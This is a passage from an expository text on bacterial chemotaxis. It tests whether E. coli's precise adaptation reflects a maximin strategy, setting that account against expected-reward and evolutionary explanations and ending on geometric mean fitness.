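Here $r_0$ is the tumbling rate without any attractant, and $c(t-s)$ is the concentration the cell encountered $s$ seconds earlier. A high concentration at that delay makes a tumble less likely where $K$ is positive and more likely where $K$ is negative.

The measured response has a positive lobe followed by a negative one, so the cell in effect adds up recent concentrations and subtracts older ones. Wong-Ng, Melbinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*, describe it with the formula

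$$K(t) = K_0\,\lambda e^{-\lambda t}\Big[\lambda t - (1-A)\frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2}\Big],$$

where $K_0$ sets the strength of the response and $\lambda$, about 1 per second, sets how quickly the memory fades. The total integral of $K$ is $K_0A$. For aspartate, an amino acid that attracts *E. coli*, $A$ is 0, so the two lobes have equal areas and cancel. With $\lambda = 1$ per second, the positive lobe lasts for the first two seconds.

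A total integral of zero means precise adaptation, the return of the cell's turning rate to its earlier level after a lasting change in concentration. Suppose the concentration suddenly rises by $h$ and stays there. By time $t$ the cell has added up the response function from 0 to $t$, so with $A = 0$ its tumbling rate has fallen by the fraction

$$h\int_0^t K(s)\,ds = hK_0\,\frac{(\lambda t)^2}{2}\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

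This peaks after two seconds. After ten seconds it is below 1% of its peak, and the cell is tumbling about as often as it did before the rise.

According to the formula, a concentration that rises by $g$ every second lowers the tumbling rate by a constant $gK_0/\lambda$, because the recent concentrations the cell adds are always higher than the older ones it subtracts. A precisely adapting cell therefore responds to changes in the amount of food and ignores the amount itself.

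Real adaptation is only approximately precise. Dufour and colleagues cite measurements of better than 80% precision for many signals at micromolar concentrations, and precision fails when the receptors are saturated. Recovery from a very large change, such as the sudden addition of 1 mM aspartate, takes around ten minutes. The response to serine, another amino acid, has a small positive integral, with $A$ about 0.03, although the same chemical pathway handles both signals.

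### Drift up a gradient

In a shallow gradient, Wong-Ng and colleagues give the cell's average velocity towards higher concentrations as $\chi\nabla c$, where $\nabla c$ is the steepness of the gradient and

$$\chi = \frac{\alpha u^2}{3\sigma^2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\sigma t}K(t)\,dt, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1-\langle\cos\varphi\rangle}{\tau_r}, \qquad \sigma = 2D_{\text{rot}} + \alpha.$$

In these formulas, $u$ is the swimming speed, $\tau_r$ is the average length of a run in seconds and $\varphi$ is the angle through which the cell turns in a tumble. $D_{\text{rot}}$ measures how quickly collisions with water molecules rotate the cell during a run. The cell loses its direction at rate $\alpha$ from tumbles alone and at rate $\sigma$ from tumbles and collisions together. In Wong-Ng's experiments, runs lasted 1.15 seconds on average. With an average $\cos\varphi$ of 0.3 and a $D_{\text{rot}}$ of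 0.1, $\sigma$ is about 0.81 per second, so the cell keeps its direction for little more than a second.

The factor $e^{-\sigma t}$ appears because old information loses its value as the cell turns. A rise in concentration during the last half-second is a good sign that the cell is heading towards food. A rise four seconds ago is a poor one, because the cell has probably turned since. The negative lobe comes later than the positive lobe, so this factor shrinks it more, and the weighted integral stays positive even when the plain integral is zero. Substituting the formula for $K$ gives

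$$\chi = \frac{\alpha u^2K_0}{3\sigma^2}\times\frac{\lambda^2(\sigma + A\lambda)}{(\sigma+\lambda)^3}.$$

This is still above zero at $A = 0$, so a bacterium with precise adaptation does climb gradients. If its response is the maximin one, it is a maximin agent that searches for food. The two-site agent that could not randomize stayed put because its only alternatives were blind guesses, whereas a bacterium can keep checking whether conditions are improving and change its behavior when they are not.

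The formula also shows how much precise adaptation slows the cell. Raising $A$ from 0 to 0.03 makes the cell about 4% faster when $\lambda$ is 1, or about 7% faster when $\lambda$ has the value that maximises speed, roughly $2\sigma$. A response with no negative lobe ($A = 1$) would make the cell more than twice as fast, so the lobe would be a handicap if climbing steady gradients were all that mattered.

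### Climbing and staying

A bacterium also has to stay near food once it has found it, and this favours a different response. Without sensing, a population of cells spreads out by diffusion at a rate $D = u^2/3\sigma$. If the integral of $K$ is not zero, the length of a run depends on the local concentration, and so does $D$. It rises with concentration at the rate

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha u^2}{3\sigma^2}\int_0^\infty K(t)\,dt.$$

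If $n$ is the density of cells, the net flow of cells is $n\chi\nabla c - \nabla(nD)$. In a profile that never changes, the density eventually settles where this flow is zero, which gives

$$\frac{\nabla n}{n} = \frac{\chi-\beta}{D}\,\nabla c.$$

Cells therefore gather at the peaks only if $\chi$ is larger than $\beta$. The difference $\chi-\beta$ is proportional to $-\int_0^\infty(1-e^{-\sigma t})K(t)\,dt$, so making $K$ more positive at any delay helps the cell climb but makes it worse at gathering.

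The table gives both measures for several values of $A$, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.81$ per second. The measures are in units of $\alpha u^2K_0/3\sigma^2$.

| Total integral ($A$) | Climbing ($\chi$) | Gathering ($\chi-\beta$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no negative lobe) | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| 0 (precise adaptation) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| −1 | −0.03 | 0.97 |

Cells with no negative lobe climb quickly but end up rarer at the peaks than elsewhere, because their longest runs start where food is richest and take them away from it. Cells with $A = -1$ drift slightly downhill at first but gather strongly at the peaks in the long run, because they turn so often there that they have trouble leaving.

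Clark and Grant had already identified this conflict in *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State Behavior* (2005). They assumed that a good strategy maximises the attractant a bacterium meets before it divides, and found that the best response for one task is bad for the other. A single measure of performance must therefore weight the two tasks, and the weights depend on the environment. Celani and Vergassola proposed using the worst case to avoid having to specify the environment.

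### The highest minimum uptake

In a summary of the talk *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, which has the same title as the paper, Vergassola states the result as "the highest minimum (MaxiMin) uptake of chemoattractant, in any field thereof". A field here is a concentration profile, which may vary in space and time. The policies are the possible response functions, the environments are the profiles, and the value of a policy in an environment is the amount of attractant the bacterium takes up.

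That value has to be an average, because tumbles are random and any cell can have a run of bad turns that takes it away from the food. No response can guarantee high uptake to each bacterium, although IPhT's *Bacterial chemotaxis as a game against nature* (2009), the announcement of a seminar by Vergassola, describes the guarantee as one "for individual bacteria". The minimum is over profiles, and within each profile the uptake is averaged over the cell's random path, just as Wald took the maximum over distributions and averaged over samples.

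The minimum uptake also has to be measured against a baseline, because a profile with no attractant gives every bacterium an uptake of zero. If nature could choose that profile, all responses would have the same guarantee. One natural baseline is a bacterium that swims and tumbles the same way but senses nothing.

The table gives a simple version of the maximin problem if only two environments are possible, a long slope where uptake depends on climbing and a lasting peak where it depends on gathering. A response's guarantee is then the smaller of its two scores. As $A$ rises, the climbing score rises and the gathering score falls, so the guarantee is highest where the two are equal. The scores differ by $\beta$, which is zero exactly when the total integral of $K$ is zero. The maximin response is therefore precise adaptation, with a guarantee of 0.14. Randomising between responses wouldn't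 raise the guarantee, because both scores change linearly with $A$, so a mixture does no better than a single response with the same average $A$.

This result depends on giving the two scores equal weight, which is a convenience rather than a fact about bacteria. Changing the weights changes the best $A$ fairly little. It is 0.07 if gathering counts twice as much as climbing, and −0.12 if climbing counts twice as much as gathering.

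A bacterium that maximised the average of the two scores would make $A$ as large as possible if the slope's probability were above about 0.83, and as small as possible if it were lower. Precise adaptation would be among the best responses only at 0.83, the least favourable prior, where every value of $A$ would do equally well. But this sharp contrast with the maximin response comes from holding $K_0$ fixed while $A$ varies. Clark and Grant combined climbing and gathering into one objective, without a worst case, and also obtained a two-lobed response close to the measured one.

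### Why the background level matters

A more general argument for expecting a zero integral from maximin does not require weighting the two tasks. Suppose the attractant forms a single round hill that never changes, on top of a uniform background. Nature chooses the height of the background and where the bacterium starts. The background adds the same amount to the uptake everywhere, so it does not affect which way the bacterium should go.

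If the integral of $K$ is not zero, the bacterium responds to the background, which is irrelevant, and nature can pick a starting place where that response does harm. If the integral is positive, a high background lengthens all the bacterium's runs, so nature can start it at the top of the hill, which it will leave sooner than a bacterium that senses nothing. If the integral is negative, a high background shortens all its runs, so nature can start it far from the hill, which it will take longer to reach.

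To compare this harm with the benefit of climbing, let $w(x,t)$ be the uptake that a bacterium with no senses can expect from time $t$ onwards if it is at $x$. For weak responses, sensing changes the expected uptake at the rate

$$\chi\,\nabla c\cdot\nabla w + \beta\,c\,\nabla^2 w.$$

The first term is the benefit of drifting towards places with better prospects. The second is the effect of wandering more or less than usual. Near the top of the hill $\nabla^2w$ is negative, since any move leads to somewhere worse, and far out it is positive. When the hill is very low compared with the background, making it a hundred times lower shrinks the first term by a factor of ten thousand, because $\nabla c$ and $\nabla w$ each shrink by a factor of a hundred. The second term shrinks by a factor of only about a hundred, because $c$ is mostly background and barely changes. The second term therefore outweighs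 the first if the hill is low enough, however small $\beta$ is.

Only a response with $\beta = 0$ avoids this. It leaves only the first term, which is positive everywhere on the hill because the concentration and the expected future uptake both increase towards the top. On any single stationary hill, a precisely adapting bacterium that climbs will therefore do better on average than one that cannot sense, wherever it starts.

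The argument does not extend to literally every profile. Suppose attractant first increases towards the left, then disappears, and a large patch appears on the right. A bacterium that started in the middle and climbed the first gradient is now further from the food than one that wandered at random. Precise adaptation can't prevent this, because the early signal was real and simply pointed the wrong way. Such losses cancel out if we average over starting places spread evenly through the profile. Split the profile into waves, and let $a(t)$ be the strength of a wave whose peaks are $2\pi/k$ apart. Its contribution to the gain is proportional to

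$$(\chi-\beta)\,k^2\iint a(s)\,a(t)\,e^{-Dk^2|t-s|}\,ds\,dt,$$

and the double integral is never negative, however the wave changes over time. With $\beta = 0$ the bacterium therefore gains on average from sensing, provided the profile changes slowly compared with its memory. But for evenly spread bacteria a negative $\beta$ would bring an even larger gain. The case for precise adaptation thus depends on nature being able to choose whether the bacterium starts in a rich place or a poor one, as well as the profile. As with the two-site agent, the maximin answer depends heavily on what the uncertainty set contains.

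These calculations also assume that the response is small enough to be linear, which is not true for some profiles. Dufour and colleagues restate the claim, saying that precise adaptation guarantees a minimum performance "in any environmental condition". But in their own simulations of steep gradients, a cell's rapid climb can change its internal state so much that it stops responding to the gradient, and it stays in that state unless its motors can also adapt. A worst case over all profiles would have to include such gradients.

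### Regular and complex environments

The difference between evolution in regular and complex environments resembles the difference between minimax and maximin. If a species lives in the same kind of profile for many generations, selection can fit its response to that profile. The response is in effect chosen after the environment, as in $\min_e\max_\pi V(\pi,e)$. If the profiles keep changing, one response has to serve all of them, so it is in effect chosen before the environment, as in $\max_\pi\min_e V(\pi,e)$.

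In the simple two-environment problem, suppose $A$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A species that always lived on long slopes would evolve $A = 1$ and score 0.31, while one that always lived around lasting peaks would evolve $A = -1$ and score 0.97. The minimax value is the lower of these, 0.31. A species that might meet either environment can guarantee only 0.14. On this account, precise adaptation suggests that *E. coli* evolved in conditions too varied for it to specialise.

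Evolution optimises the response, since nothing in the cell compares profiles or calculates a minimum. Genes determine how much of each enzyme the cell makes, the enzymes determine $K$, and cells with a better $K$ leave more descendants. The IPhT seminar announcement attributes the response to evolution in hostile natural environments. But even if a response has the highest minimum uptake in a model, selection may not have favoured it in *E. coli* for that reason.

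Biologists often explain adaptation as a way to keep the receptors sensitive over a wide range of concentrations, much as our eyes adjust to bright and dim light. In his maximin account, Vergassola instead attributes it to fluctuations in the attractant over space and time. Celani, Shimizu and Vergassola (2011), in *Molecular and Functional Aspects of Bacterial Chemotaxis*, reached the same conclusion by deriving an equation for a swimming bacterium's position over distances much longer than a run. When they optimised the response function, they obtained the curve seen in experiments, and adaptation to the background level of aspartate came from the fluctuations that bacteria sense along their paths.

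Such fluctuations are plausible in nature. Wong-Ng and colleagues point out that bacteria in a growing colony consume the attractant around them, and that chemotaxis probably matters most when attractant is scarce, so a gradient may not last long. Celani and Vergassola co-wrote that 2016 paper, which states the claim more cautiously than they had in 2010. The group found that bacteria with imperfect adaptation climbed steady gradients faster. They wrote that the best degree of adaptation depends on the environment, and that perfect adaptation "might" be best if the fluctuations are strong enough.

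## Tests of the maximin account and rival explanations

If *E. coli* evolved precise adaptation because it gives the best guaranteed performance, the bacterium should do worse than an imprecisely adapting cell in some environments. The theory predicts that imprecisely adapting cells climb long, steady gradients faster. Wong-Ng and colleagues tested for this disadvantage by comparing how fast bacteria climbed such gradients.

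### Speed races

They cut channels 4 mm long into plastic. Each channel had a reservoir with 1 mM of an amino acid at its far end and a stream of plain fluid at its near end, so the concentration rose evenly along the channel. They then added bacteria to the stream and photographed the channels every five minutes. Bacteria from one culture could enter either a channel with aspartate, to which *E. coli* adapts precisely, or one with serine, to which it does not.

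Serine and aspartate might attract the cells with different strengths, so a faster advance in serine would not by itself show that imprecise adaptation helps. The group therefore ran a third race, up an aspartate gradient with 30 µM of serine everywhere. The serine gives the cells no direction to follow, but it stops them from adapting precisely to aspartate. The table gives the speed of the tenth most advanced bacterium over the first half-hour, with run lengths measured separately at a range of concentrations.

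| Gradient | Average run, relative to 1.15 s without attractant | Speed of advance (µm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Aspartate | 1.0 at all concentrations | 0.85 ± 0.14 |
| Serine | Rises from 1.0 to 2.1 | 1.5 ± 0.2 |
| Aspartate with uniform serine | Rises from 1.7 to 2.1 | 1.31 ± 0.07 |

The leaders in the third race advanced 54% faster than the leaders in plain aspartate, though the error bars run from about 30% to 80%. Faster swimming does not explain this, because swimming speeds were about 15 µm/s in each case.

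This is far more than the drift formula predicts for a slight imprecision. For serine, where $A$ is 0.03, the gain is only about 4% with the measured memory of one second. Wong-Ng and colleagues put the gain at 7%, which fits a memory of 0.56 seconds, the value that maximises drift.

Most of the difference comes from the longer runs. If we keep $A$ at 0 and lengthen runs in the formula to 1.7 to 2.1 times the usual length, with the same memory and strength of response, the drift increases by 33% to 41%. The group also attributes the faster advance largely to run length. But a cell with two-second runs could still adapt precisely if it always returned to that length. The races therefore show that *E. coli*'s usual run is too short for the fastest climbing, but they are weaker evidence that returning to a fixed run length is itself a handicap.

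The formula may also explain why the usual run is so short. The next table compares climbing, $\chi$, with how sharply cells gather at a lasting peak, $\chi/D$, for a precisely adapting cell with a one-second memory. Both are relative to their values for a 1.15-second run.

| Average run (s) | Climbing | Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.3 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| 3.2 | 1.44 | 0.74 |

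Bacteria climb fastest with runs of about 3.2 seconds but gather most sharply with runs of 1.17 seconds, almost exactly the measured run length. The close match may be luck, because the calculation assumes that the strength of the response does not change with run length. Still, it is consistent with staying near food being quite important to the bacterium.

None of this contradicts the maximin account, which allows precise adaptation to be slower in a steady gradient. Serine is harder to explain, because if the worst case ranges over every possible profile, the argument for a zero integral applies to any attractant, yet runs double in length as serine rises from 1 µM to 3 mM. Serine is also hard to dismiss as less important to the cell. Wong-Ng and colleagues point out that *E. coli* consumes it before other amino acids, and that when a colony spreads from a point, the ring of cells following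 serine leads the ring following aspartate. To keep the maximin account, we would have to suppose that the two amino acids come in different sets of profiles, or that receptor chemistry prevents precise adaptation to serine. The group also suggests that the degree of adaptation may change as a colony grows, since growth alters the mix of receptors.

### Averaging over gradients

Older models reach a similar response by maximising an average. Strong, Freedman and colleagues, in *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli* (1998), looked for the rule that gives the fastest expected climb up a steady gradient. They reasoned that at every moment a tumble either raises or lowers the cell's expected future progress, so the best rule is deterministic. An agent that maximises expected reward can always do so with a deterministic rule. The apparent randomness of real tumbles is only weak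 evidence against the model, because the cell's heading drifts and its signals are noisy. Strong and colleagues show that a fixed threshold then produces roughly the spread of run lengths that biologists observe.

Their simplest case is a cell that can measure instantly how fast the concentration is changing. It should tumble when its heading is more than some angle $\Theta$ away from the direction of steepest increase. As a fraction of its swimming speed, its average progress up the gradient is

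$$R(\Theta) = \frac{\sin^4(\Theta/2)}{2D_{\text{rot}}\tau - 2\big[\sin^2(\Theta/2) + 2\ln\cos(\Theta/2)\big]},$$

where $\tau$ is the length of a tumble, about 0.15 seconds. With $D_{\text{rot}}\tau$ at 0.02, $R$ peaks at 0.61 when $\Theta$ is about 77°. The cell should therefore keep going even when it is a long way off course, because a tumble takes time and may leave it facing a worse direction, while random collisions may turn it the right way for nothing.

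A cell senses only the rate of change, so it cannot work out its angle unless it knows how steep the gradient is. Let $g$ be the rate of change it would measure if it swam straight up. If it tumbles whenever the measured rate falls below a threshold $s$, it is in effect using the angle $\arccos(s/g)$. Strong and colleagues choose the $s$ that maximises

$$\int P(g)\,R\big(\arccos(s/g)\big)\,dg,$$

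where $P(g)$ describes how common each steepness is in the bacterium's environment. This is the expected-reward objective with $P$ as the prior, and the best threshold depends on $P$. If the steepness hardly varies, the best $s$ is about $0.22g$. If it varies a lot, the best $s$ is lower.

In the maximin version of the same problem, the best threshold is $s = 0$, which means the cell tumbles whenever the concentration is falling. A higher threshold fails when the gradient is so shallow that even the best heading doesn't reach it, because the cell then tumbles constantly. A lower threshold also fails in shallow gradients, because the cell never tumbles. Only $s = 0$ gives the same progress at every steepness. That progress is 0.59, only 4% below the best possible for a known steepness. A cell tuned to one steepness gains this 4% but makes no progress in a gradient five times shallower.

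So maximin gives a simple rule here with almost no loss of average progress. For the same reason, finding that a bacterium uses a threshold near zero would not show that it follows maximin, since a cell that maximises its average progress may use nearly the same threshold.

Real signals are much noisier than this. Strong and colleagues also calculate that a cell that can barely detect the gradient should tumble about 0.37 times a second, but bacteria without attractant tumble about 1.2 times a second, roughly three times as often. The predicted run of 2.7 seconds is close to the 3.2 seconds from the drift formula, so two different calculations suggest that *E. coli* tumbles too often to climb as fast as possible. Strong and colleagues note that runs in 0.1 mM serine are about three times as long as usual, which agrees with their prediction, but that aspartate has no such effect. They chose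 to give no weight to staying close to a peak because they thought arriving quickly probably matters more. We would expect the mismatch if that judgement was wrong.

### Climbing and staying without a worst case

Clark and Grant gave weight to both tasks. They maximised the climbing score plus $w$ times the gathering score, holding the overall size of the response fixed, and found that the best response has the form

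$$e^{-t/\tau_r}\Big[1 - w\Big(\frac{t}{\tau_r} + \frac{t^2}{2\tau_r^2}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\tau_r$ is the average run length. They fitted this curve to measurements of single flagellar motors after a brief pulse of attractant. The best fit was $w = 0.56$, with runs of 0.9 seconds, and the curve matched the data well.

The total integral of this response is proportional to $1 - 2w$, so adaptation is precise only if $w$ is exactly one half, which the compromise doesn't require. Clark and Grant argue separately that precise adaptation keeps the duration of runs within a useful range. A run much shorter than a second covers too little ground to outpace the diffusion of the attractant, and a run longer than about ten seconds drifts off course. If the integral were not zero, a large change in the background concentration could push runs outside this range. On this explanation, precise adaptation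 keeps the swimming machinery working properly, and the argument doesn't involve a worst case over food profiles.

However, the good fit does not favour averaging over maximin. Clark and Grant point out that maximising any increasing function of the two scores gives a response from the same family. Maximising the smaller score, as a maximin agent would, also gives a response from this family. The table shows the scores for several members of the family.

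| Response | Climbing | Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Best for climbing alone ($w = 0$) | 0.71 | −0.53 |
| Precise adaptation ($w = 0.5$) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Best fit to the data ($w = 0.56$) | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Highest minimum of the two ($w = 0.74$) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Best for gathering alone | −0.42 | 0.90 |

If the two scores count equally, maximin gives $w = 0.74$, which does not fit the data well. It would give 0.56 if gathering counted 3.6 times as much as climbing. The scores measure different things, so equal weights have no special justification. A supporter of maximin can choose weights that fit, but a supporter of averaging can choose weights too. The measured curve is good evidence that both tasks have shaped the response, but it does not show how evolution combined them.

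Clark and Grant's reason for including both tasks is similar to maximin. They argue that a bacterium cannot know how large its surroundings are, so its response should work both in a small space, where it will soon settle into a steady state, and in one too large to cross before it divides. They also make a testable prediction about two mutant strains, one with defects in the two enzymes that add and remove methyl groups and another with a defect in an enzyme that deactivates CheY. Neither strain's response has a negative lobe, so both should climb a gradient at first but end up most common where attractant is scarce.

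### Other responses in changing environments

A policy's guarantee is the best only among the policies compared. Many calculations, including the one by Celani and Vergassola, assume that tumbles take no time, which rules out a bacterium that stops where the food is. Soyer and Goldstein (2011), in *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis*, dropped this assumption. In their model, a patch of attractant moves slowly along a line, and each response is scored by the average concentration its cells meet. They compared a cell that reacts to changes in concentration, as *E. coli* does, with a simpler one that tumbles more where there is more attractant.

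The simpler response was better when the cell's sensitivity was low. It relies on very long tumbles, which keep the cell in place for about fifty times as long as it would take to swim from the centre of the patch towards its edge. It fails when sensitivity is too high, because the cell then stops at the first trace of food. At high sensitivity, reacting to changes was best and scored almost the highest possible average. At intermediate sensitivity, a mixture of the two did better than either. Soyer and Goldstein suggest that ancient bacteria may have begun with the simpler response, which needs no memory and might need no dedicated receptors, and switched to reacting to changes as their sensors improved.

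*E. coli* is highly sensitive and tumbles for only a fraction of a second, so these results agree with its behaviour. They also give a reason for that behaviour that doesn't depend on the worst case. For a cell with *E. coli*'s sensors and motors, reacting to changes is the better way to raise average uptake around a single slowly moving patch.

Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, simulated a wider range of conditions. In their model, peaks of attractant rise and fall at random, and they varied the peaks' duration and spacing. Fitness was the rate of cell division, which they took to be the inverse of the time a cell needed to encounter a fixed amount of attractant. For each set of conditions, they improved every response by repeated mutation and selection.

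They added a response they call the speculator. A cell with this response compares the recent concentration with a long-term average, tumbles persistently if conditions are better than usual, and swims away when they decline. In a test with two peaks that rose and fell in turn, a cell that responded like *E. coli* tracked the top of a peak closely but was slow to leave it. The speculator wandered more around the peak but moved to the growing one sooner. Its behaviour closely matches measurements of another bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*, grown with oxygen.

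*E. coli*'s type of response had the highest fitness in every set of conditions that Godány and colleagues tried. The speculator almost equalled it when peaks were close together and changed slowly, because a higher peak was then often nearby. The researchers tuned each response afresh to each set of conditions, so they did not show that one fixed response wins everywhere. If one did, maximin and expected reward would both select it, whatever the prior. They instead measured how well a response can do when tuned to a single environment, $\max_\pi V(\pi,e)$ for each $e$, whereas the maximin account concerns a single response that has to serve all environments.

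The simulations also required *E. coli*'s type of response to have a total integral of exactly zero. They therefore show that a precisely adapting cell can beat the speculator, but not whether a slightly imprecise one would do better still. A direct test would let the integral evolve while the same cells passed through many kinds of environment. Wong-Ng and colleagues note that a laboratory version would need gradients that fluctuate in a controlled way.

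### What swimming costs and what it is for

All these models count the food that a cell meets but ignore the considerable resources it uses to swim. Lisevich, Colin and colleagues (2025) report in *Physics of swimming and its fitness cost determine strategies of bacterial investment* that the swimming apparatus makes up 2% to 8% of *E. coli*'s protein, depending on how the cells are growing.

Researchers engineered a strain in which they could turn the production of flagella up or down, and grew it in competition with cells that had none. The more flagella the cells made, the worse they competed. They also swam faster at first, but their speed levelled off at about the number of flagella that ordinary cells make in a rich medium. Beyond that point, extra flagella made the cells less competitive without making them faster.

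Bin Ni and colleagues found that *E. coli* puts more resources into swimming when its food is poorer, even when there are no gradients to follow. The Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology's *Costs and Benefits of Motility in E. coli* (2020) summarises their hypothesis that cells make this investment before there is anything to find. Lisevich and colleagues describe the investment as proportional to the potential benefit of finding more food, which is greater when the food at hand is poor. Consistent with this, their own measurements with limited carbon showed that motility rose as growth slowed. It appeared to follow the level beyond which more swimming would bring no further benefit.

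This looks more like maximising an expected gain than guarding against the worst case. If we measure a cell's success against that of a cell with no flagella, the worst environment for a swimmer is one with nothing to find, such as a well-stirred liquid. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* notes that making the swimming apparatus can significantly slow growth there. A swimmer's worst-case payoff is therefore negative, while a cell without flagella always scores zero, so under maximin *E. coli* should not swim at all. The maximin account avoids this conclusion only if it takes the flagella as given and covers only how best to use them, or if it leaves environments with nothing to find out of the uncertainty set.

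The evidence on investment is not decisive either. A maximin policy can also respond to observations such as slow growth, for example if a starving cell has little to lose. Other explanations don't involve foraging. Cells are smaller when they grow slowly, and one group has argued that they produce more flagellar protein only to keep the number of flagella per cell constant. Lisevich and colleagues add that these explanations may be compatible and may partly reflect differences between strains and growth conditions.

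Alternatively, swimming may help a population spread into new territory while food is still plentiful. If so, a cell's uptake of attractant is the wrong reward, and a guarantee of uptake may be irrelevant. *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis* (Frankel, Pontius and colleagues, 2014) shows that the reward can be chosen separately from the environment. In one of its simulated tasks, cells collect food from a small drop that spreads out and disappears. In the other, cells try to reach a permanent site as soon as possible, and the score is the inverse of the average arrival time. The best way to swim depended on the distance to the source and the time available, which is why the paper studies populations whose members behave differently. Only the first task resembles the one in the maximin account.

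Colonisation also changes a cell's environment, because a spreading colony eats the attractant behind it and so creates the gradient that its leading cells climb. For those cells, climbing quickly probably matters more than staying at a peak, and the speed races suggest that serine's longer runs help them do so. This may be why the serine ring travels in front, although serine being the first food consumed could explain it just as well.

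### How much information the cell uses

The final measurements concern how well *E. coli* senses gradients. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell calculated how accurately a cell could measure a concentration if it counted every molecule that reached it. Even such a cell would make errors, because molecules arrive at random. Berg and Purcell found that a cell could in principle detect the change in concentration over one run, and concluded that bacterial chemotaxis was close to the physical limit.

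Henry Mattingly and colleagues published a test of this idea in 2026. They measured the activity of CheA, the enzyme that the receptors control, inside single cells. They used this to estimate how much information the enzyme's activity carries about the changing concentration, and compared it with the information in the arriving molecules. Endres (2026) reports in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* that the enzyme's activity carries only about 1% of the information in the molecules. Some cells did better than others, but even the best were far below the limit.

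The cell loses proportionally less speed than information. Betancourt, Leighton and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete turn strategies emerge in information-limited navigation*, show that when information is scarce, the best possible climbing speed grows with the square root of that information. A hundred times as much information would therefore make a cell at most about ten times as fast. In Mattingly's simulations, an ideal cell that used every arriving molecule drifted a few times faster than a real one.

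*E. coli* makes good use of the little information it receives. Betancourt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it climbed at about 70% of the highest speed a tumbling cell could reach with that information. In a shallow gradient, the cell received about 1% of a bit per run. This figure is separate from the 1% of information that gets from the cell surface to CheA. In their two-dimensional model, a cell that reversed direction instead of tumbling would climb 1.4 times as fast with the same information.

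An earlier version of Mattingly's paper, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), considers why the cell loses so much. *E. coli* packs its receptors into dense clusters, whereas a cell limited by counting molecules would do better to spread them evenly over its surface. The paper suggests that the limit comes from the demands of more accurate sensing, or from other tasks the cell also evolved to perform, such as staying at peaks.

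Endres adds that the cells may not need more information, and mentions the maximin account in support. On this view, a generalist that secures a minimum uptake in any profile can function well with a poor sensor. Endres also cites a study of how fast bacteria drift, in which performance varied by only a few percent across a wide range of noise levels. Other researchers have argued that noise may even be useful, because it produces occasional very long runs that help a cell explore.

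But maximin does not imply poor sensing. Celani and Vergassola's argument concerns how a cell should weight past concentrations, not how accurately it should measure them. A maximin agent that recalculates its plan may be better off without some information, but a bacterium with an inherited response does not recalculate. With a better sensor, it could still reproduce its old behaviour by adding noise, so its highest achievable guarantee could not fall. Maximin therefore does no more than expected reward to explain why evolution would discard information that takes no resources to gather. If accuracy does take resources, either objective could favour a poor sensor, depending on how much uptake the extra accuracy would bring. Mattingly's few-fold gain is in drift up a gradient, not in uptake. Supporting Endres's suggestion would require showing that better sensing brings much less in the profiles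 where the cell's uptake is lowest.

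## What natural selection favours when environments vary

Types that leave more descendants become more common, so we can work out what natural selection favours by following their numbers through good and bad years. The maximin account assumes that evolution favours whichever response does best in its worst environment, but natural selection has no step that identifies a worst case.

### Why growth follows the geometric mean

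Suppose a type of organism reproduces once a year, and its numbers multiply each year by a factor $W$ that depends on the conditions. After $t$ years, a starting number $N_0$ has become

$$N_t = N_0\,W_1W_2\cdots W_t.$$

Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, take logarithms to turn this product into a sum:

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{N_t}{N_0} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{u=1}^{t}\ln W_u \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_e p(e)\ln W(e).$$

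Here $p(e)$ is the probability of a year of kind $e$. If the years are independent, the law of large numbers makes the average logarithm approach its expected value, just as it did earlier for rewards that add up. In the long run the type therefore multiplies each year by about

$$G = \prod_e W(e)^{p(e)},$$

which is the geometric mean of its growth factors. In a large population with room to grow, the type with the highest $G$ eventually dominates.

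A specialist's population might multiply by 2 in good years and by 0.1 in bad ones, while a generalist's multiplies by 1.2 every year.

| Chance of a bad year | Specialist's arithmetic mean | Specialist's long-run growth | Generalist's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.81 | 1.48 | 1.2 |
| 17% | 1.68 | 1.20 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.62 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 0.81 | 1.2 |

When 20% of years are bad, the specialist has more offspring on average, but the generalist usually outgrows it. In a typical decade, with two bad years, the specialist's population multiplies by $2^8 \times 0.1^2 = 2.56$, while the generalist's multiplies by 6.19. The specialist's expected population after ten years is 124 times its starting size, but 88% of that comes from the 11% of cases in which no bad year occurs.

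Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, repeats an example from Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen. Each year a population's size is multiplied by 1.1 with probability 0.9 and by 0.3 with probability 0.1. Its expected size rises by 2% a year, but the geometric mean of the yearly multiplier is about 0.97, so the population is virtually certain to die out. Among a huge number of such populations, nearly all would disappear within a thousand years and a few would become enormous.

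The geometric mean also differs from the worst case. The specialist's worst case is 0.1 and the generalist's is 1.2, so maximin picks the generalist however rare bad years are. Selection, however, favours the specialist until about 17% of years are bad. Maximising $G$ is the same as maximising the expected value of $\ln W$, which is the expected-reward objective with a logarithmic utility function and the true frequencies of the environments as the prior. Because the logarithm is concave, bad years count for more than they do in the arithmetic mean.

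The two rules agree if a bad year kills every specialist, because the specialist's geometric mean is then 0 whenever bad years have positive probability. Even if only one year in a hundred is bad, the specialist has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

The type with the higher geometric mean fitness may take a long time to pull ahead. When a bad year is not fatal and 20% of years are bad, the specialist has a 38% chance of being ahead of the generalist after ten years, a 27% chance after a hundred, and a 1% chance after about a thousand. Autzen and Okasha warn that the type with the higher geometric mean may spend a long time close to extinction. In a small population, it can also die out by chance before its advantage shows.

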